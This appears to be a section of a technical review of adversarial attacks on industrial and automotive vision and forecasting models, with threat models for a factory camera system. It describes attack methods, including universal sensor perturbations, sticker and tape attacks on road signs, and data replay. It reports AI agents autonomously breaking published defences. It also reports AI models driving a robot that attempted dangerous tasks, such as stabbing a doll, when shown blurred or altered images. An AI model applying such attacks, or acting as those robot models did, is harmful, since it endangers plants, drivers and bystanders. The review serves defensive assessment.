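Whether an error rate falls within the range for a SIL depends heavily on the measure used. The survey's classifier for handwritten digits was wrong on about 4 of 10,000 ordinary images. If a safety function relied on a single answer from it less than once a year, that error rate would fall within the numerical range for SIL 3. If the classifier instead made ten safety decisions a second and every error was dangerous, it would fail about 14 times an hour, more than a million times the limit for SIL 1. Meeting a numerical limit would not be enough to qualify the classifier for a SIL, because the limits apply mainly to random hardware failures. The standard deals with software faults through requirements on how engineers develop and check the software.

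Meyers and colleagues also wrote that every component has to meet the standard on its own, so they left out defences that use a separate detector. But a SIL applies to the whole safety function, so engineers can count a light curtain towards it if the curtain stops the arm when a hand breaks its beam, whatever the camera's model outputs.

### Half a second per attack

For the survey's experiments, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The defences included adding noise to the training images, reducing the precision of inputs or outputs, withholding uncertain answers and retraining on attacked images. They tested hundreds of combinations of defences, settings and eight types of attack. Some attacks used the model's gradients, one needed only its final answers, and one pasted a patch onto the image. Each attack used 100 images and ten iterations.

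Every defence made the models less accurate on ordinary images, and none helped against all eight attacks. The study also measured computing time, which few earlier studies had done. Attacks took about half a second per image on average, though the patch attack took only a few milliseconds. The study divided the number of errors by the computing time to get a failure rate per second, and every configuration missed safety-critical standards by several orders of magnitude.

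That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the seconds measure computing time, not time in service. The researchers acknowledge that a faster computer running the same model makes more errors per second. A conveyor delivers parts at a fixed pace, however fast the computer is. Slower defences look safer for the same reason, and most of the modest improvements in failure rate came from slower computing, with little gain in accuracy.

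The experiment was also too small to show that any configuration was safe. Even if a model had withstood an attack on all 100 images, the rule of three would only have put its error rate below about 3%. A test of this size can still reject a bad model, which is how the researchers propose to use it. The comparison also left out the usual form of adversarial training, which teaches the network the correct labels for attacked images. The retraining method instead labelled these images as a separate "adversarial" class.

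The thesis uses the timing measurements to screen models. Meyers divides total attack time by the number of errors to get the average time to failure, then compares it with training time. For example, if 50 seconds of attacks cause 80 errors, the average is about 0.6 seconds. If the model took three hours to train, the attacker has a large advantage, and the developer can reject the design early.

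Meyers then used survival analysis, a statistical method common in medicine, to estimate how design choices affect this time. Deeper networks were not more robust, and cheap 8-bit processors produced more robust models than the usual 32-bit ones. Models that cost several dollars to train could be broken with pennies' worth of computing, but someone attacking Magic Eye would also need information about its networks and a way to reach a conveyor several metres up.

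Meyers also built *deckard*, software that makes large sets of such experiments reproducible. A plant could use such a tool to rerun its tests after every model change, but an expert would still have to design new attacks for a new defence.

### Attacks as a substitute for dust and glare

Meyers and colleagues argue that attack results put an upper limit on natural failures. Dust, lens flare or a failing sensor might alter an image harmfully by chance, but an attacker looks for the worst alteration. If this limit were reliable, a plant could replace millions of ordinary photographs with a short attack test.

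The argument holds only if natural disturbances stay within the perturbation budget, and they often don't. One of the survey's attacks could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range, or 8 levels out of 255. A lamp that fades by 10% exceeds that limit. If a camera bracket slips and shifts the picture by one pixel, values along the edge of a dark bolt can change by 100 levels or more, although a person would hardly notice. A model could withstand every change in the attack test and still fail under either condition.

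The attack also has to find a harmful change whenever one exists. The researchers concede that their attacks are not provably the best, and ten iterations is a short search. A certified defence would meet this condition, but only for changes within its own budget.

Even where the limit is valid, it may be too high to be useful. A model that fails on 80% of attacked images might fail on only 0.1% of dusty ones, and the plant would still have to collect dusty images to find out.

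### Printing, lighting and downtime

Most of these tests alter an image file directly. A tester who wants a sticker that still works once printed and photographed can use expectation over transformation, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as standard for models with random components. The tester simulates the photograph at many angles and brightness levels, calculates how to change the sticker for each version, and averages those changes. With 30 versions, each step of the search takes about 30 times as much computing. The printed sticker may still fail because the ink does not match the intended colours or the film reflects the lamp.

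The number of physical tests grows quickly. Suppose a tester tries five sticker designs on two materials, under four lighting conditions, from five angles and with two cameras. Repeating each combination ten times takes 4,000 photographs. Taking the photographs is quick, but a person has to attach the stickers, adjust the lamps and change the cameras. If a combination never fools the model in ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

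Testing on the production line could delay production, in addition to the cost of the specialist's time. At Škoda's usual pace, stopping the conveyor for an hour would delay about 52 cars. The simulated section at Škoda's FabLab avoids this delay, but it may not have the same dirt, vibration and light as the real line. A sensible compromise would be to run most tests at the FabLab and repeat the most successful ones on the line during planned downtime.

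### AI agents that break defences

AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 could not be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could break published image defences without human help. They searched 612,495 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of manual work, which left 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

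The agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to complete four tasks in order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, ran the defended model correctly for 31 of the 51 published defences, made it possible to calculate gradients for 22, carried out a successful one-step attack on 13 and extended this to a multi-step attack on 11. An attack counted as a success if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

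Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results in the version of the paper published that July.

| Attacker | Published defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4, July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents, July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

These models are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. In March 2025, much of the difficulty came from untidy or outdated code. The models broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. This problem could also arise in plants, where software often stays in use for years.

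The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. At the higher price, testing Magic Eye's ten networks four times a year would cost about $150. In the earlier example, specialists would need 80 weeks to do this testing, although the agent would not replace all of their work.

A plant learns more from a failed attack when the agent is strong. Suppose 90% of defences are breakable. If an agent that breaks 37% of all defences fails against a particular one, the chance that this defence is breakable falls only from 90% to 84%. If the agent breaks 87% of all defences, the chance falls to 23%. A cheap test with a weak agent is therefore useful mainly when the attack succeeds, while a failed attack by a strong agent provides some real reassurance. Attackers with access to the model can use the same agents, which makes attacks cheaper too.

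*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also devised new attack algorithms, which outperformed more than 30 existing ones in experiments on language models.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that evaluation is becoming harder as research shifts to language models. Researchers struggle to define a harmful answer, attackers can write almost anything, and companies update their models without notice. Image classifiers were easier to evaluate because errors were clear, there was a fixed limit on how much an attacker could change the image, and researchers could search automatically for the worst input. Even so, robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations still lack rigour.

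A bolt classifier that runs on the plant's own computer still has most of these advantages. If the plant instead sends its photographs to a general-purpose model on a supplier's server to check for worn bolts, the supplier could change the model the day after a test, and the plant might not know to test again.

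## Experiments on factory data and the attackers they assume

Researchers have attacked models that forecast machine failures or find defects, and small changes to the data usually caused large errors. Most of these experiments assume an attacker who can rewrite sensor readings or image files inside the plant's systems. Such an attacker could also do harm in simpler ways, so a high error rate in an experiment does not by itself mean that a plant is in danger.

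### Attacks on forecasts of engine life

Most of the forecasting experiments use C-MAPSS, a public NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines. Each engine develops a fault and runs until it fails, while 21 sensors record values such as temperature and pressure during each operating cycle. A forecasting model takes a window of recent values and estimates the engine's remaining useful life in cycles. The dataset has four subsets, ranging from FD001, with one operating condition and one type of fault, to FD004, with six conditions and two types of fault.

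*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) describes an early white-box attack on FD001 that used an ε of 0.3 and raised the typical error of three networks by 194% to 234%. One network's error rose from about 6 cycles to 19. If readings run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of a sensor's range, and an engineer looking at a chart might well notice it.

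Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, cut the budget to 0.01, or 1% of the range. They aimed for forecasts that were too high, which they considered more dangerous than low ones because they delay maintenance. They also wanted a single pattern u that would work on almost any window x, whatever its true remaining life y:

f(x + u) > 1.1 × y,  with ‖u‖ ≤ 0.01

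The program starts with a pattern u of all zeros and goes through the recorded windows one by one. Whenever u fails to push a forecast more than 10% above the true value, the program finds the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to u, and trims any value that exceeds the allowed limit. It stops after three passes or once the pattern works on 99% of the windows. Without an attack, one of the two networks overestimated remaining life by more than 10% in 28% of test cases. With the pattern added, it did so in 87% of cases, and with a pattern computed on the other network, which was trained on data from the same engines, in 85%.

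Basak and colleagues argue that a universal pattern makes real attacks more feasible because the attacker can compute it in advance, without watching the live data. But their windows cover 80 cycles and each new window overlaps the last, so one reading appears in up to 80 windows, in a different position each time. The pattern generally requires a different change in each position, while someone who tampers with a sensor can alter each reading only once. A lasting attack of this kind would therefore need access to the software that assembles the windows. A person at the sensor could still prepare an attack on one particular forecast.

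Attackers may not need data from the same machines. In *DODEM*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) trained substitute networks on each of the four subsets and used them to craft changes of up to 0.1 for the others. On FD002, attacks crafted with the substitute trained on FD001 raised the target networks' average error to 79.9 cycles, compared with 46.7 for a substitute trained on FD002 itself.

In the 2021 experiments by Richards and Forsythe, attacks on image classifiers succeeded at most a third of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge. This result differs because the two tests measure different things. An attack on a classifier has to push the input across a boundary between classes, whereas any change to a forecast adds to its error. The four NASA subsets also come from one simulator with the same sensors, so the attacker still knew a great deal about the target. Plants that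 run a standard machine may be in a similar position, because an attacker could record data from another machine of the same model, but nobody else has a Magic Eye to record from.

In Gungor and colleagues' defence, a detector sends unusual-looking windows to an adversarially trained network and the rest to an ordinary one. This preserves accuracy on clean data if the detector works. On FD003, the detector scored 98% when a fifth of the windows were under attack but only 78% when one in a hundred was, on a measure that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. Attacks in a plant would presumably be much rarer than that. The test was also not adaptive, because the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

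Other researchers have tried to make the attacks more realistic. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested forecasts for hydrogen fuel cells without looking inside the model and allowed only changes that respected physical constraints. They still found weaknesses in a recent type of network. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms* reports successful attacks on two real machine-health applications, which is unusual in a literature that relies heavily on simulated engines.

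### From a false reading to a maintenance decision

A wrong forecast matters only if it changes what somebody does. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, followed false readings through to the decision in a system where a language model reads the forecast, looks up the maintenance procedure and issues a work order. Forecasts stop at 125 cycles and carry a margin of about 28 cycles on either side. If the whole range lies above 60 cycles, no action is necessary. If the range extends below 25, the engine needs maintenance at once, and anything in between calls for an inspection. (As printed, the rule orders immediate maintenance only when the top of the range is below 25, which would require a negative forecast. The reported results fit the version given here.)

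Arunkumar and colleagues based their universal pattern on the method of Basak and colleagues. It lowered forecasts on FD001 by an average of 65 cycles. If an engine has 100 cycles left and the forecast is correct, the range is 72 to 128 and the engine keeps running. A 65-cycle drop lowers the forecast to 35 and the range to 7 to 63, so the system orders maintenance on a healthy engine. Without a defence, this happened in 70% of the windows from healthy engines.

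Hiding a failing engine was much harder than triggering needless maintenance. An engine with 20 cycles left would need a forecast of about 88 cycles for the system to leave it alone. The strongest attack could lower a typical forecast by 67 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. Even an idealised attacker who replanned the attack for every window could hide only 22% of the failing cases. The easier attack also does less financial damage, since needless maintenance costs an assumed $200, compared with $50,000 for a missed failure.

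The asymmetry may be specific to this network, but it shows why Basak and colleagues' success rate should be interpreted with care. By their measure, a forecast of 23 cycles for an engine with 20 left counts as a successful attack. They chose a relative threshold because even a small overestimate near the end of an engine's life can be disastrous. That would be true for a plant that schedules maintenance for the last possible cycle, but a plant with a margin of 28 cycles would make the same decision with either number.

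The results also depend on which subset is tested. On FD004, a universal pattern fitted to the model raised the typical error only from 14.9 to 19.5 cycles and triggered needless maintenance in 5% of healthy windows. Basak and colleagues tested only FD001, the simplest of the four subsets.

The language model also made errors of its own. When Arunkumar and colleagues included the decision rule in the instructions to Qwen3-14B, an open model, false readings led to a harmful decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Without the rule, the rate was zero, but only because the model also ordered an overhaul for all 300 unaltered queries.

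ConfGuard's main defence relies on the physical fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise and can fall by at most one cycle per operating cycle. If a forecast departs too far from the engine's recent history, the system refers the decision to a person. The table shows how often an attack triggered needless maintenance on a healthy engine in FD001 under each defence.

| Defence | Universal pattern | Adaptive attack |
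|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Statistical detector of unusual readings | 0% | 50.4% |
| Comparison with the engine's history | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The adversarial training in the table follows *RobustPdM* (Siddique, Kundu and colleagues, 2023), which extended the one-step and multi-step attacks to data from many sensors and trained forecasting models to resist them. Here, the training raised the typical error on clean data only slightly, from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles.

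The last figure in the table applies to an attacker who gets one attempt against an unaltered history. An attacker who makes repeated attempts can lower the forecasts a little at a time, so that each false value becomes part of the history for the next. An idealised version of this attack caused needless maintenance in 64% of healthy windows. An attacker who only wants disruption can set off the check on purpose, and doing so sent 96% of decisions to a person. Arunkumar and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter the forecasting model, the thresholds or the monitoring software. A real intruder who has reached the sensor data may be able to alter these too.

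### Attacks on defect detectors

Plants have few photographs of defects, so many inspection models learn only from photographs of defect-free products and flag anything unusual. Researchers usually evaluate these models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defective item as more abnormal than a randomly chosen defect-free one, which is 50% for a model that guesses at random.

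The lack of defect photographs also makes these models hard to protect. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that leading detectors remained vulnerable even when given adversarially trained networks. For one detector, adversarial training on images did not work because there were no images of defects to attack. PatchGuard's own method creates artificial defects for training.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports results on MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of 15 kinds of object such as bottles and cables. PatchGuard scores 92.7% on clean images and 68.3% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255. The paper's own method, which uses only four example photographs, scores 97.7% and 76.2%, so the attack still increases its share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 2% to 24%. PatchGuard withstood attacks better than this method on two other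 sets of industrial photographs.

Another common defence is purification, which is meant to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the detector. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) found that the purifier can also remove the defect, since the defect and the attacker's changes are both small departures from a normal picture. The detector then misses many faulty items. The paper proposes using one model for both purification and detection.

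Models that do learn from labelled defects are vulnerable too. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) tested a visual-inspection classifier and found that each of three standard attacks cut its accuracy below 30%. Ready-made defences gave uneven results, and adversarial training worked best.

A budget of 8/255 applies to pixels in an image file. To use these attacks, someone would have to alter the image between the camera and the model. A supplier or visitor who can touch only the product would need a physical attack, and success with image files does not show that a printed or painted version would work.

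### Robustness without an attacker

Two inspection studies from 2026 use "robust" in their titles to mean something other than resistance to attack. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests small language models that accept images and can run on a plant's own computers. The benchmark has nearly 12,000 questions about 410 product photographs, some of which the researchers darkened, or blurred as a moving assembly line would. Some questions are badly phrased or refer to things not in the picture. Arunan and colleagues state that these problems represent ordinary use, not deliberate attacks.

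A dishonest user could still use one of their examples. A model correctly reported exposed copper wires when asked neutrally whether a cable had defects, but it reported intact insulation when told to "Confirm that there are no major defects in the object shown". An employee who wanted the cable to pass could phrase the request that way without knowing any machine learning.

*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) defines "robustness-aware" as testing under artificial image degradation and sending uncertain cases to a person. Its classifier for steel surface defects correctly classified 99.3% of clean test images. Accuracy fell to 87.8%, then 38.5% and 33.7%, as the amount of blur, noise and brightness change increased. The study includes no deliberate attacker.

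The system's human review would not necessarily stop an attack. A case goes to a person if the classifier's confidence is below 90%, which happened for 237 of the 270 clean test images, including the two it misclassified. An attacker could try to avoid review by making the classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Reviewing a random selection of confident answers would catch some of these errors.

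A plant manager who searches for "robust" inspection could easily find these papers and assume that they cover sabotage, though the researchers did not claim that. For most plants, the problem they tested may also be more urgent than sabotage, since every camera gets dirty and few plants have a known attacker.

### What outsiders can reach

Attack experiments often give the attacker more access than outsiders have. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about who can access their models and data. About a third (32.8%) said that outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the outputs. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box attack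 requires, and 6.6% gave them access to the training data.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that respondents allow with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Respondents who allow outsiders this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
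| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Eight of the eleven attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but hardly any respondents set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes impractical numbers of queries and should concentrate on attacks that need fewer than 100. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is higher, however, which makes the mismatch smaller. About 24% of respondents (the sum of the last three categories with a number) allow at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the eleven attacks. The high query requirements mainly protect the 15.5% who allow fewer than 100 queries and the 36.5% who allow none.

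Despite these mismatches, Grosse and colleagues found that all six types of attack they considered remain applicable, because some respondents' systems met the necessary conditions for each type. This does not mean that anyone had attacked those systems. The six types were adversarial examples, two ways of corrupting training data, copying a model, and two ways of extracting information about a model's training data.

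The respondents were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through social media, professional groups and personal contacts in spring 2023. Most worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and about 9% were in the car industry or its suppliers. Seventy of the 271 left some questions unanswered. Respondents could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. The access figures also cover only outsiders, but several of the people most likely to interfere with a factory camera work for the plant or do business with it.

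In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues called for research on more plausible attackers whose goals, knowledge and abilities are stated. They questioned the usual rule that an attacker may make only tiny changes to an image chosen by someone else, since few real attackers have a reason to follow it. Grosse and colleagues tested the assumptions about access in their survey, but each plant's operators have to work out for themselves who would attack it and why.

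### A threat model for Magic Eye

A useful threat model for Škoda's conveyor cameras would be specific enough for a tester to act on. The following example uses an invented attacker.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A person who can reach the conveyor during maintenance but has no login |
| Goal | Keep Magic Eye from reporting one sheared bolt until it causes a stoppage |
| Knowledge | The general type of network and photographs of similar bolts, but no copy of the model |
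| Feedback | None, because alerts go only to maintenance staff |
| Permitted change | One printed patch next to the bolt, up to three centimetres square |
| Beyond reach | The cameras, their lighting, the computer and the operators' app |
| Success | No alert for the bolt in 20 successive circuits |
| Other safeguards | The network that flags unfamiliar objects, and any scheduled inspections |

The attack is much harder because it succeeds only if no circuit triggers an alert. If a patch fools the system on 95% of circuits and the results are independent, the chance of avoiding an alert across 20 circuits is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice the results are correlated, because the same patch under the same lamp tends to work every time or fail every time, and the attacker can't find out which before the first alert.

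The patch would also have to get past the autoencoder, the network that flags unfamiliar objects. A test that checks only whether the patch fools the bolt classifier would therefore exaggerate the danger. But even if the autoencoder flagged the patch, an operator who went to look might peel it off and never notice the bolt.

### Four possible attackers

Other people could have other reasons to deceive an industrial system. The table compares four of them. One supplies a part that a plant inspects by camera. For the other three, the example is either Magic Eye or a failure-forecasting system.

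| Attacker | Goal | Access | Easier alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | Stop production | The conveyor or machine, in person | Jam the chain, cut a cable, smear the lens |
| Supplier hiding defects | Get poor parts accepted | The parts before delivery, and news of which ones the plant rejects | Falsify certificates, paint over flaws, send good parts as samples |
| Dishonest employee | Conceal skipped maintenance | The app, the machine and the work records | Dismiss the alert, sign off work that nobody did |
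| Intruder on the network | Extort money or cause lasting disruption | Readings, images or alerts | Lock the computers, delete alerts, replay old data |

The saboteur has the least reason to use an adversarial example, because anyone who can attach a patch to the conveyor can also damage it. A patch would be useful only for hiding the damage until the saboteur had left, and the saboteur could do that without a patch by damaging a part that Magic Eye does not photograph.

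An even simpler option for a dishonest employee is to dismiss a correct alert in the app. Neither a robust model nor an attack test would prevent this, but having a second person review a sample of dismissed alerts might.

A supplier most closely resembles the attacker assumed in the research literature. It legitimately controls the object in front of the camera, has a lasting financial motive, and learns from the plant which parts failed. If it delivers 500 flawed castings a week with slightly different surface finishes, it receives up to 500 results from the inspection system each week. In two weeks, it could collect as many as most published black-box attacks need. If surveyed, the plant's staff would probably say that outsiders cannot query its model.

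These queries are slow and expensive because the supplier has to make each part and cannot set the brightness of individual pixels. But the supplier does not need to calculate anything. It could keep using whichever finish gets the most flawed parts accepted, and if the plant asked, the change would look like ordinary manufacturing variation. The supplier also has easier options, such as painting over a crack, which would deceive a human inspector as well as the camera. A finish that misleads only the model would fail as soon as somebody looked at the part.

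### Could an intruder do worse directly?

An intruder who can change sensor readings by 1% can often replace them altogether. They could record a healthy machine for a month, then feed the recording to the forecasting model while the real machine wears out. They could do the same to Magic Eye with an old photograph of a sound bolt. This requires neither knowledge of the model nor a carefully calculated pattern, and it would fool a robust model as easily as any other because the data are genuine. If the intruder can also reach the machine's controls, they may be able to stop or damage it directly.

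The main objection is that a subtle false forecast may go unnoticed for longer than a stopped conveyor, which staff notice within minutes. If a model overestimates a bearing's remaining life, staff have no reason to investigate until the bearing fails, and then they may blame ordinary wear or a poor model. An intruder who wants to cause repeated losses, or to avoid being traced, could prefer false forecasts to one conspicuous act.

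A false forecast only removes a warning, so the intruder still has to wait for a fault. Suppose a press breaks down about once every two years and an intruder suppresses its warnings for three months. The chance of a breakdown is only about 12%, but across 100 such presses the intruder could expect about 12 breakdowns. The method therefore suits a patient intruder with access to many machines better than someone with a grudge against one plant.

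Replayed data can be stealthy too, so the objection is a stronger argument for false forecasts in general than for crafted changes. A replay might even pass ConfGuard's physical check, which allows a healthy engine's forecast to stay at the 125-cycle maximum. The check would not detect a recording that starts before the wear becomes visible.

Crafted changes have an advantage over replayed recordings when someone compares the readings with what the machine is doing. If a press is running at an unusually heavy load, last month's recording will show the wrong current and temperature, and an operator may notice. A small crafted change keeps both looking right. Crafted changes are also the better choice for an intruder who can alter the readings slightly but not replace them.

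The argument that an intruder could do more harm directly also holds only if they can reach something more damaging than the forecast. If a plant follows the government guidance and denies its AI systems permanent access to the control network, an intruder in the forecasting system may be unable to stop any machines. Corrupting the forecasts could then be the most harmful attack available, although replaying old data would usually still be easier than crafting new data.

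Against this intruder, protecting the readings is therefore more useful than making the model robust. A second sensor with its own connection would expose both a replay and a crafted change, unless the intruder had reached it too. A technician who checked the machine by hand would also expose both. Sensors that digitally sign and time-stamp their readings would make either kind of tampering detectable, unless the intruder controlled the sensor.

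None of this helps against the supplier, who never touches the data. The camera accurately records a real part, and the attack succeeds only if the model misjudges it. A plant that inspects bought-in parts by camera could start its testing with this case, using flawed samples in every finish that a supplier could plausibly deliver.

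## Staged attacks on commercial products and records of real ones

Experiments on recorded data can show that a model is fragile, but not whether an attack would work on a finished product or whether anybody has tried one. Researchers have staged attacks on commercial products, mostly cars, and some of the attacks worked. Evidence of malicious attacks is much scarcer. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real cases, of which none took place in a factory and only one was an undisputed crime.

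### Tesla and Mobileye, 2019 and 2020

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes three attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Two targeted the models that interpret the car's camera images. An image on a television in front of the windscreen switched on the wipers, and stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane. For the third, the researchers broke into the system's software and steered the car with a wireless gamepad.

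Tesla replied that it had already fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack, with updates in 2017 and 2018. It announced no change in response to the wiper and lane-marking attacks. It called the television used in the wiper attack "not a real-world situation" and, on the lane markings, pointed out that drivers can override the steering at any time. It also said it had never seen any of this research affect a customer. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla praised the work but ruled the report ineligible for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

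Later in 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's camera system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the system's model.

In February 2020, the US security company McAfee published the results of 18 months of work on a camera system from the supplier Mobileye, which was in over 40 million vehicles. Its researchers designed four stickers that made their own classifier misread a speed-limit sign, and the stickers also worked on two Teslas from 2016. They then removed stickers until only a two-inch strip of black tape was left, and the camera still read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph. In a demonstration, the cruise control began to accelerate and the driver braked. Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that this happened only if the driver had switched on the assistance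 function in a particular sequence.

The researchers chose the tape without calculating anything. Their own laboratory classifier had correctly read signs with stickers in random places, so in this respect the commercial camera was easier to fool.

Mobileye told Beene that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, and that the system was designed to assist drivers, not replace them. It said self-driving cars would also use maps and other data. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, which suggests they still read it as 35. This was an informal observation, not a test of drivers, but if it is right, the sign was an adversarial example in the usual sense.

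McAfee gave both companies several months' warning, telling Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Both thanked the researchers but expressed no plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said newer versions dealt with the problem, and the researchers failed to fool a 2020 vehicle in what they called very limited testing. The improvement therefore came with new hardware, and many older Teslas kept the vulnerable camera.

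Mobileye also had to respond to a demonstration in which a drone projected false road signs. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports that a display lasting a tenth of a second was enough to fool the driver-assistance system. Mobileye did not count this as spoofing, because it defines spoofing by how a human would be expected to interpret the same input. That test is reasonable for a sign in plain view, but many people would not notice one shown for a tenth of a second.

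### Four cars on the roof of a car park

Each of these projects tested one or two car models, too few to show how common the weakness was. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a camera. Because they had no access to the cars' software, they designed each attack on two publicly available vision models.

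Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one car that could recognise both. The six versions of the attacks and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each one three times. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, as first published | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
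|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

Both successful attacks were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and each worked on all three attempts. The published success rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate had also fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

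Wang and colleagues suspected that one cause was a design feature they call spatial memorisation, in which a car's software remembers a sign it has recognised until the car has passed the sign's location. They showed each of four cars a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still registered the sign.

An attack that hides a sign from a car with this feature has to succeed every time the camera could recognise the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. Suppose the camera gets five independent looks and each attack has a 50% chance of success at each look. The chance of hiding the sign is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the chance of making a false one appear is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Both attacks would have a 50% success rate in papers that report the average per image.

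The researchers recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks to account for this feature. Even when the attacker knew everything about the model, success rates fell from 48–87% to 5–45%. On models the attacker did not know, the average fell from 39% to 13%. The SIB researchers had also designed an attack that makes false signs appear, and by the same calculation it succeeded 64% of the time on such models.

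Memory can't fully explain these results, because the only car the attacks fooled did store stop signs in this way, and all six versions failed against the only car that didn't. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the systems to find out why.

The tests also do not rule out attacks that work occasionally. Three failures in three attempts show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 63%. The cars drove at 5 mph for safety, so they took over 20 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The extra time probably made the signs harder to hide. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this counts every car from five brands, which assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system.

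The researchers informed all the manufacturers, including the maker of the vulnerable car. Under an agreement with the companies, the paper lists five candidate models without identifying the four that were tested, so a buyer of one of the five can't tell whether theirs is the vulnerable one.

### Depth cameras and robot arms in 2026

The most recent product tests involve equipment closer to what factories use. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. If the scene contains a repeated pattern such as stripes, the software may match a stripe in one view with the wrong stripe in the other and calculate the wrong distance.

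In one test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. Patterns can also make an obstacle appear farther away. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, but the university's account does not include manufacturers' names or success rates.

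Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said that such errors can also occur without an attacker, for instance in front of a fence. Warehouses and plants are full of regular patterns, including shelving, safety fences and rollers. Her team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, and also modified the AI models. A plant with a stereo-guided robot might want such a fix even if it did not fear sabotage.

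The RoboSpoof tests put general-purpose AI models in control of a real two-armed robot with three cameras. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, an article on a Russian security news site, describes 900 trials with five current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave the robot five dangerous tasks that it should have refused, such as lowering a live power socket into water or stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll. (The socket had no power and the containers were empty.)

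With clear pictures, the models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials. They attempted it in 263 when the pictures were blurred, and in 291 when the researchers altered the video to make the objects look harmless. With blurred pictures, Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the tasks and the other four models attempted 97% to 100%. A separate AI model judged whether the robot had attempted each task, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. The figures measure how often the models made dangerous decisions, not how likely an injury was.

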